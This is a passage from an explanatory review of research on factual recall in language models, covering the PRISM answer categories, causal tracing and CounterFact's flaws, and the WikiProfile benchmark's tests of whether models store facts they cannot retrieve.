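PRISM is meant to collect clean examples of each category, not to classify every answer. If a model says that Jean Marais was a citizen of France however the prompt is worded, but also associates the name with France, the answer cannot count as exact recall. It cannot count as a heuristic example either, because those all come from invented subjects. The paper's opening example, Astrid Lindgren's birthplace, would probably be excluded for the same reason. The exact-recall category contains only 191 facts for GPT-2 XL and 601 for the larger Llama 2 13B.

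### How reliable the checks are

GPT-2 XL cannot recall facts about invented subjects, so its stable answers about them must come from something else. Of these answers, 8,352 matched exactly one kind of filter and 1,771 matched none, so the filters missed about a sixth of the two groups combined. For example, the model linked the invented Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, perhaps because of Arthur Schopenhauer. More than half of the missed answers were about which country an invented city was the capital of, where the name filter does not apply.

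Page views give some protection against such errors, but they measure how well known a subject is, not whether the model has stored a particular fact about it. A model can be trained on a lot of text about a politician without learning where they were born. Page views may also be a poorer guide for newer models. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro could complete 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth, so low page views are weak evidence that such a model lacks a fact.

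The stability check can also misclassify answers, because a model that has stored a person's place of death may answer differently when the check uses unusual wordings such as "succumbed at" or "expired at". Saynova and colleagues chose the threshold of five wordings by inspecting examples, and they note that researchers have not agreed on how to measure a model's confidence.

In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) measure stability inside the model instead. They record its internal state just before it answers, then change the question's wording, format, context or language and measure how far the state moves. They remove the shifts that all questions share, then divide the remaining movement by the typical distance between two facts of the same type.

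Shi and colleagues reworded questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly. The model answered the reworded questions correctly 83.8% of the time for facts with stable internal states and 66.3% of the time for the others. Internal stability therefore helps predict which answers will stay correct when the question is reworded. But it doesn't rule out a name cue, since Jean is a French name in every wording.

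### Causal tracing and the "known" facts in CounterFact

Classifying answers matters most for causal tracing, a method for finding which parts of a network contribute to an answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it for facts. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, they record all the internal states and the probability of "Seattle".
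2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model loses information about the subject and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean state, for one word at one layer, and see how much of the probability returns.

The indirect effect of a state is the answer's probability in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. A large effect means this state alone carries much of the information that the noise removed.

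Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of GPT-2 XL's answer by an average of 18.6 points. Restoring the state at the last word piece of the subject's name, in layer 15 of 48, brought back 8.7 points. Each layer contains attention and an MLP, which processes each word piece separately. At the subject's last word piece, restoring the MLPs' output brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention's output up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

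Meng and colleagues also created CounterFact, a set of facts that researchers now often use for this kind of work. GPT-2 XL answers 1,209 of them correctly, and researchers have treated these as known. Saynova and colleagues applied their filters and page-view threshold to them:

| | A filter matches | No filter matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 page views or fewer | 172 | about 193 |
| More than 1,000 page views | 338 | about 478 |

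The filters matched 510 facts: 335 for the wording, 155 for the name and 20 for both. About 365 facts had few page views, so the model had probably not memorised them. Only about 478 of the 1,209 facts (40%) passed both checks. A match does not prove that the model guessed, so the 510 may include many stored facts. The 478 may also include lucky guesses, because CounterFact has only one wording per fact and the researchers could not check whether answers stayed the same across wordings.

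Some CounterFact prompts give away the answer regardless of the subject. One ends "professionally plays the sport of ice", so the answer is "hockey". Others contain a "not" that makes the reference answer wrong, as in the statement that a medical association's expertise is not in the field of medicine. A language model wrote the text before the blank.

The corrupted run helps find such prompts, since adding noise to the subject should lower the probability of a recalled answer. The noise raised the probability for 22 of the 1,209 facts and lowered it by less than 40% for another 37. This test can't detect name cues, however, because the noise destroys the name as well as whatever the model has stored about its owner.

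*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses the CounterFact prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", whose correct answer is Virginia. The paper keeps only facts that have single-token answers and for which the noise has a large enough effect. This prompt would pass both filters even if the model copied "Virginia" from the road's name.

### A peak that one third of the answers produce

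Saynova and colleagues repeated causal tracing on 1,000 answers from each PRISM category. They divided each effect by the probability that the noise had removed, so that high-probability answers would not dominate the average. In GPT-2 XL, only exact recall showed the clear peak in the middle MLPs at the end of the subject's name. For guesses and ordinary text, the late layers at the last word of the prompt mattered most. For heuristic answers, no single position was decisive. The two Llama 2 models gave similar results.

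They then mixed 330 exact-recall answers with 340 heuristic answers and 330 guesses. The average again showed the peak at the subject, although 67% of the answers came from categories that did not show it on their own. As a hypothetical example, if restoring a state recovered 70% of the lost probability for recalled answers and 10% for all others, the average would be 0.33 × 70 + 0.67 × 10, or about 30%. A graph of averages would show a clear peak at that state, even though the effect is small for most answers.

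Because of this mixture, a peak in the average is only weak evidence that any particular answer was recalled. The mixture does not prove that Meng and colleagues had averaged over guesses, and Saynova and colleagues do not claim that it does. The exact-recall results support Meng and colleagues' account of where recall happens.

The comparison also depends on which answers they trace. The main results use the highest-probability answers in each category. With the lowest-probability answers, the last word of the prompt mattered more, so the results may partly reflect how confident the model was.

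Saynova and colleagues got similar results with a method that cuts the attention connections from the subject to the end of the prompt. This lowered the probability of the answer by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for ordinary text. For heuristic answers, it raised the probability when the cue was the wording and lowered it slightly when the cue was the name. The small drop for name cues is surprising, because a model that uses a name has to get information from it. The researchers say more work is needed to explain it.

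### Classifying answers from the model's internal states

To test whether the categories leave different traces, Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify an answer's category from only the causal-tracing effects at three positions in the prompt. It chose the right category for 72% of held-out answers from GPT-2 XL, 78% from Llama 2 7B and 74% from Llama 2 13B. Chance is 25%, since the four categories had equal numbers of examples.

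Anyone who uses the classifier to select recalled facts would probably miss some and include answers that were not recalled. With GPT-2 XL, it recognised 180 of 250 exact-recall answers and labelled 52 of the others as heuristic. It also labelled 45 answers from other categories as exact recall, so a fifth of its recall group was mislabelled. That fraction would be larger in a test set with a smaller share of recalled answers.

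The classifier's accuracy may also come from differences that have little to do with recall. All the heuristic examples use invented subjects and all the exact-recall examples use real ones, so the classifier could partly be telling familiar names from unfamiliar ones. The 1,322 exact-recall examples for GPT-2 XL also come from only 191 facts, each asked in several wordings. If wordings of the same fact appeared in both the training and test sets, the classifier could have recognised facts it was trained on. A fairer test would use real people whose facts are known to be absent from a model's training text.

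A classifier trained on one model may not work on another. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models and found the expected MLP pattern in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, the early attention layers mattered more than the MLPs, so a missing MLP peak in a Qwen model is not evidence of guessing. Choe and colleagues selected CounterFact facts only by whether the model answered correctly, so their averages may mix recall with guesses too.

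Saynova and colleagues acknowledge other limits. PRISM covers seven relations and uses prompts that begin with the subject and models that generate text from left to right. They also found some questionable examples that the filters missed, and signs that models use the names of things other than people as cues.

### Testing whether a fact is stored

Calderon and colleagues classify facts instead of answers. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money.

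To test whether a model has encoded this fact, meaning stored it in some form, the researchers give it the Wikipedia text up to the words "along with bassist" and ask it to continue. In a second version, a direct question about the bassist follows the text. The model answers each version eight times and passes a version if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. The fact counts as encoded if the model passes either version.

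The model knows the fact if it correctly answers all four questions given without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two ask which band Paterson formed. The researchers test the model on these questions both with and without thinking.

The encoding test always runs without thinking. In one of the paper's examples, a model does not know that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. It may still know that Oasis formed in Manchester and that new bands played at the Boardwalk in the 1990s, and with thinking it could combine these facts to reach the right answer.

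The two tests sort facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each for five of the 13 models:

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall: encoded, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 43.5 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking: encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 20.3 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
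| Recall failure: encoded, not known | 10.9 | 12.2 | 19.0 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding: not encoded, known only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure: neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded nearly all the facts, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that these models' main weakness is retrieving facts, not storing them.

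The "inference without encoding" profile comes closest to a category for guesses. For a fact with this profile, the model may have reasoned from other facts or made an educated guess, or the encoding test may have missed a stored fact. The profile covers at most 3.2% of facts for any model, and it includes only answers that need thinking. A guess the model can make without thinking would probably pass the encoding test too, and the fact would then count as direct recall.

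Asking for the fact in both directions removes many easy guesses. The question-writing pipeline discarded a fact if any of its questions had more than one correct answer. "Which actor was a native French speaker?" would fail, so the benchmark could not include Marais's native language in that form. The pipeline sometimes adds a detail to give a reverse question only one correct answer, as in asking which film by the Manetti Bros. premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. A model might still name the right film because it knows only one by those directors.

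The benchmark's multiple-choice questions are easier to guess. In one, Paterson forms a band with three former members of Friends Again, and "Friends Again" is one of the four options. It can be ruled out from the question alone, which raises the guess rate from 25% to 33%. For nine of the 13 models, the reverse questions were easier than the direct ones in this format, although they were harder for most models without options. Calderon and colleagues infer that models store the link in both directions but have trouble retrieving it in reverse.

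Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, give another reason for caution about recognition. They taught eight open models invented facts, and the models learned to judge whether an answer was right before they could produce it. After further training replaced an answer with a new one, the models often accepted both. Recognising the right answer therefore doesn't show that a model would reject a wrong one. To allow for guessing, Davidson and colleagues subtract the accuracy a model would get by always giving the more common verdict, for example 90% if nine out of ten proposed answers are correct.

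### Whether the passage gives the answer away

The encoding test gives the model far more information than a normal fact probe. The passages have a median length of 100 words, long enough for the implicit leakage that Cao and colleagues found when they gave BERT paragraphs with the answer hidden.

Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by screening the facts with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model selected possible answers from 10,000 Wikipedia pages, then checked whether the text before each answer allowed only one completion and whether a reader could guess that completion from common sense. The screening prompt rejects "Iran" as the completion of a passage that gives the Persian name of the Strait of Hormuz. It accepts the actor Vincent Price as the person who speaks on Michael Jackson's "Thriller". Of 33,709 candidates, 12,031 passed these checks.

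The two requirements partly conflict. A passage that allows only one answer must contain a lot of information about that answer, which makes it easier to guess. One passage that the screening prompt accepts describes a refurbished ancient stadium in Athens that hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of "the first modern Olympics". A model that knows where those games took place could give this answer without having stored anything about the stadium.

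Random guesses would rarely pass the encoding test. If a model answers correctly 20% of the time, independently each time, the chance of at least five correct answers out of eight is about 1%. But a model that gives the same plausible answer all eight times passes whenever that answer is right.

Calderon and colleagues did not measure the guess rate with a control, such as passages about invented subjects or about events after a model's training. In their appendices, they check the grading, the pass threshold, the number of responses and the quality of the questions.

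The smallest model's score can serve as a rough estimate of the guess rate. Gemma 3 1B passed the encoding test for only 14.3% of the facts, including any it had stored, so a weak model cannot guess the answer from most passages. Correcting for guessing at that rate lowers GPT-5's share of encoded facts only from 95.3% to 94.5%. A stronger model probably guesses better, but even a guess rate of 50% would leave GPT-5's share at about 91%.

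The guess rate matters much more for weaker models. Gemma 3 27B passed the encoding test for 76.4% of the facts, but correcting for a 50% guess rate would reduce this to 53%. The other 24 points or so would be lucky guesses from the passage. If the model could not answer the questions about those facts without the passage, they would all count as recall failures and make up three quarters of the 31.6% of facts in that profile. The claim that models store facts they cannot retrieve is therefore safer for GPT-5 than for Gemma 3 27B.

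Thinking provides some indirect evidence that the encoding test measures more than guessing. It let GPT-5 and other models trained to use it answer questions about 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. We would expect this difference if the test detects stored facts, but facts that are easy to guess from a passage may also be easier to work out with thinking.

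A direct control would have to replace every identifying name and date in a passage, keep the rest, and score the model's completions against the original answer. Changing only the band's name in the Love and Money passage would not be enough, because the model could still recognise the band from the other members' names. The guess rate would probably be close to zero for Bobby Paterson and much higher for the first modern Olympics. The control would be affordable, since running the whole benchmark on a frontier model costs about $500 and the encoding test uses only two of the ten questions.
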